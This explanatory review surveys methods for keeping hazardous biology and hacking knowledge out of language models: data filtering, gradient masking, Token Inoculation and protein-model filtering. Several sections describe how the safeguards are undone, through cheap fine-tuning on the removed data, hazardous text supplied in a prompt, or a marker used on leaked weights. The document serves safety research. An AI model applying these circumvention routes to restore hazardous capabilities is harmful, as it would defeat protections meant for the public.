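The main advantage of filtering is that its effects are hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens from the WMDP forget set. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't bring back hazardous knowledge in the filtered models. This makes sense, because a model that never learned something has nothing hidden to recover, unlike the networks in which restoring one number revealed a silenced feature.

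Still, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a 10,000-step training run costs only about 50 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars. However, the biology forget set consists of research papers, and someone with the right expertise could collect similar ones without writing a benchmark.

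A filtered model can also use hazardous knowledge supplied in its prompt. In one test, the filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the forget set when the researchers included the abstract with each question. These models lack particular facts, but they know enough general biology to understand them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, until the researchers also trained the model on hazardous text. No combination of defences withstood both attacks together.

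O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training data, hoping to make hazardous knowledge harder to learn later. They had a language model write two altered versions of the forget set. One contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other constantly referred to school biology. Training on these texts often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting hints in the questions. If so, some of the increase came from familiarity with the subject rather than knowledge of hazardous facts.

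They also note that filtering toxic text hasn't protected models as reliably. Their explanation is that a scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, whereas a model can pick up a general tendency like toxicity almost anywhere. By the same reasoning, filtering should work less well for dangerous skills that a model can build from benign ones.

### When harmless data teaches the skill

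The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with downloadable weights released in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot removed security-related material from two late stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

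It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
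| K3.1 Pro with the security data removed (released) | 81.0% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still gained 47.7 points over K3, which is 83% of the 57.2 points gained by the version trained with the security data. Finding a flaw in a program largely requires understanding what the program does, which ordinary coding tasks also teach. This is the best example here of a model learning a dangerous ability from benign data, although Moonshot may have missed some security material. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, so removing data from the later stages couldn't undo what K3 had already learned.

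K3.1 Pro is evidently a strong programmer, but its benchmark scores don't show whether removing the security data harmed its ordinary coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 61.2% on the company's own test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro reached 65.7%, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. These scores compare it with K3 and rival models, not with the version trained on the security data. The most informative test would be repairing security flaws, because that is the benign skill closest to exploiting them.

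### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Protein language models allow a more controlled test. They learn to predict missing amino acids in protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words, and biologists use them to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Databases record which organism each protein comes from, so a developer can exclude viral proteins without having to guess the subject of each training example, as they might with text.

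Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data filtered at four levels. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any non-viral proteins that closely resembled them.

In a 650-million-parameter model, filtering increased the prediction loss on viral proteins by about 0.4 and changed the loss on other proteins by at most 0.008. On viral proteins, the difference between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when the researchers had removed all viral proteins from the training data. For other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

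The separation looks clean, but the researchers measured the loss on other proteins with a sample of 3,000 non-viral sequences, most of which probably have little in common with viral proteins. The close non-viral relatives that the broadest filter removed would be a harder test, and an average could hide worse performance on them.

The effect on viruses was also uneven. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the correlation by 0.124 on average across 31 experiments. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models were best at predicting retroviral proteins, so the correlation had further to fall for those.

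Filtering also had less effect on predictions of whether a mutation would destabilize a viral protein than on predictions of the virus's fitness. Maiwald and colleagues think that a model learns more about some properties than about others from non-viral proteins. All proteins fold according to the same physics, so a model can learn much about the stability of viral proteins without seeing one. Even perfectly accurate labels can therefore fail to block knowledge that a model can also learn from the remaining data.

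The filtering was also cheap to undo. Further training on the removed viral proteins restored the largest model's performance for $47 to $79, and smaller models cost less. In the 650-million-parameter model, this retraining slightly worsened predictions for other proteins. The loss was larger than the one caused by filtering, but far smaller than the gain on viral proteins.

### Giving biology its own weights

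A filter has to decide whether to keep or discard each document. If it misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it, and if it removes a benign one, the model loses that knowledge. Selective gradient masking, the technique behind the controlled entanglement experiment, is meant to be more forgiving of mistakes. Shilov and colleagues developed it to collect a subject in a small reserved part of the model and then delete that part. During training, what happens depends on the label of the text:

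| Text | How the model processes it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Normally | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently labelled as something else | With the reserved weights set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | Normally | All of them |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero, a step that Wybitul and colleagues left out.

The technique should have an advantage over filtering on the unlabelled text. Suppose a biology passage appears in an article about a politician, so nobody labels it as biology. By that point in training, the reserved weights have become good at predicting biology text. They respond to the passage and take most of the change it causes, even though nothing confines the change to them. Researchers call this absorption.

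To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled and calculated

leakage = (Spanish tokens from which an ordinary model would learn as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

With a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses. With masking, when a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled tokens as it would normally learn from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

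To check the mechanism, the researchers measured how much Spanish and English text changed the reserved and ordinary weights. Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than English did, as expected. But it changed the ordinary weights almost as much as English did, which seems at odds with the low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

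Spanish and English are easy to separate because they share few words. Absorption might work less well for hazardous virology and vaccine science, and it could also remove benign knowledge. If the reserved weights respond to an unlabelled passage about vaccines, they may absorb what the model learns from it, and the developer would then delete that knowledge along with the weights.

### What happens to medicine and chemistry?

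The main experiment used the same model size, Wikipedia text and adjacent subjects as the entanglement experiment. The researchers compared masking against two filters, a weak one that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on the adjacent subjects.

To make the losses easier to interpret, the table converts them into estimates of how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict each subject equally well. A figure of 100% means as good as the model trained on everything. The goal is a low figure for biology and high figures for the other subjects.

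| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filters score above 100% on general knowledge because they replaced the removed articles with more training on the remaining ones.

Masking removed the most biology and preserved adjacent subjects much better than the strict filter did, so it clearly beats removing biology and its adjacent subjects together. Compared with the weak filter, masking left about a fifth as much biology by this measure, but the adjacent subjects lost 38% of their effective training instead of 7%. Some of that loss was intended, since articles on medicine contain biology. The rest may be the unwanted kind of absorption, and the experiment can't separate the two.

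Shilov and colleagues argue that masking offers the better trade-off because, at any given loss on adjacent subjects, it leaves less biology knowledge than either filter. But the weakly filtered model matches the finished masked model's loss on those subjects only partway through training. When fully trained, it has a lower loss on them and retains a little more biology knowledge, so a developer who cares most about vaccine science might reasonably prefer the weak filter.

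That choice would depend on how much of the target data the filter finds. In the bilingual experiment, filtering worked as well as masking when the labels caught all of the Spanish, but much less well when they caught 40% to 80% of it. The researchers expect the difference to matter more in large models, which can learn a lot from a few missed documents.

Masking was also about as hard to reverse as filtering. When the researchers trained each model on biology again, the model unlearned with RMU recovered after 13 million biology tokens, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 92 million for both masking and the strict filter. Masking also did better than the filters by the researchers' measure when the topic to remove was warfare instead of biology and the neighbouring topics were history, biography and transport. But the models are too small to answer questions about dangerous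 topics, so all these results concern how well the models predict text.

### Marking sentences instead of removing them

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, take the opposite approach. Their method, Token Inoculation, lets the model learn the hazardous material but teaches it to use that knowledge only after a special marker. It starts with an existing chat model:

1. Score each sentence in the WMDP forget set for how hazardous it is.
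2. Insert the marker before every sentence that scores above a threshold, and continue training the model on the marked text.
3. Train the model to refuse hazardous questions, to give the correct answers to the same questions when the marker comes before the answer, and to answer ordinary questions as usual.
4. Put the model into service without the marker.

The scale for the first step is the difference between the mean embedding of sentences with words about manipulating pathogens and the mean embedding of sentences with clinical words, so it contrasts the target directly with a closely related concept. The researchers had to choose a threshold on this scale, and the one they chose marked 40.5% of the forget set.

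Token Inoculation was compared with RMU and with plain refusal training, which used the same refusals but not the hazardous answers. In Qwen2.5-14B, Token Inoculation lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because a refusal counts as wrong. Plain refusal training lowered it to 1.9%, but the model also refused 97 of 166 multiple-choice virology questions, compared with 33 after Token Inoculation.

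They also asked the questions without answer options and had language models judge the replies. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous replies with usable detail | Virology answered correctly | Virology refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training | 94.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
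| RMU | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |

Token Inoculation preserved the most virology knowledge, though it still refused almost a third of the questions. RMU hardly ever refused and instead gave wrong answers. Some of these contained usable detail, a risk that a benchmark counting only correct answers would not detect.

The advantage was less clear in smaller models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the average score on biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell from 63.9% to 49.8% with Token Inoculation, but only to 56.0% with RMU. However, RMU left more of the hazardous knowledge in place, as the model scored 28.0% on WMDP biology with RMU and 17.4% with Token Inoculation.

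Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it retains knowledge of what it is refusing. To test this, they trained models to answer hazardous questions after the marker and varied the share of those answers that were correct from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. That fits their explanation, but training on wrong answers may also have disrupted the models in other ways.

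If they are right, removing dangerous knowledge makes it harder to tell dangerous from benign knowledge. The fish classifier also had to recognise its target to leave closely related concepts unaffected.

The dangerous knowledge remains in the model, and the method trains the model to output it. Anyone with the weights could insert the marker, so the researchers assume that the developer keeps the weights private and controls how text reaches the model. Under those conditions, a user gains nothing by typing the marker, since refusals of hazardous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. But the method offers no protection if the weights leak, so it would be useless for an open release like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

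### How fine a distinction can the labels draw?

Suppose a review article spends nine pages on vaccines and one on something hazardous. What the model keeps from it depends largely on the smallest unit that the developer can label:

| Method | Unit of labelling | The nine benign pages | The hazardous page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Document | Lost if the filter removes the article | Learned normally if the filter keeps it |
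| Masking | Document, with absorption within unlabelled ones | Deleted with the reserved weights if labelled hazardous, partly at risk if unlabelled | Mostly absorbed and deleted, if absorption works for close subjects |
| Token Inoculation | Sentence | Learned normally | Learned, but tied to the marker |

For protein models, each protein gets its label from the virus it belongs to rather than from what it does, so a harmless protein from a dangerous virus gets the same label as a harmful one.

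Masking might separate knowledge more finely than its labels do, because absorption depends on how the model responds to each passage, but the developer doesn't choose where the boundary falls. Labeling individual sentences gives the developer more control. However, a procedure can be hazardous as a whole even if each sentence looks harmless alone, and a classifier that scores sentences one at a time won't detect the hazard. Finer labels also need to be more accurate, and classifying sentences about closely related subjects is the same separation problem the developer was hoping to avoid.

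Labels can't separate the safe and dangerous uses of the same fact, so for dual-use knowledge the developer can only decide who gets access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model and a database of the missing material, since filtered models can use what they read. Masking could offer two versions of one model, with and without the reserved weights. But in the standard setup, the complete version learned biology only as well as an ordinary model would with 15% of the computation. Shilov and colleagues raised this to 70% by relaxing the restrictions, but then 12% remained after deletion instead of 1%.

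Both arrangements require the developer to control access to the database or the complete model. When a developer releases a single set of weights to everyone, vaccine researchers and attackers get the same model, so the developer has to include or exclude each dual-use fact for both groups.
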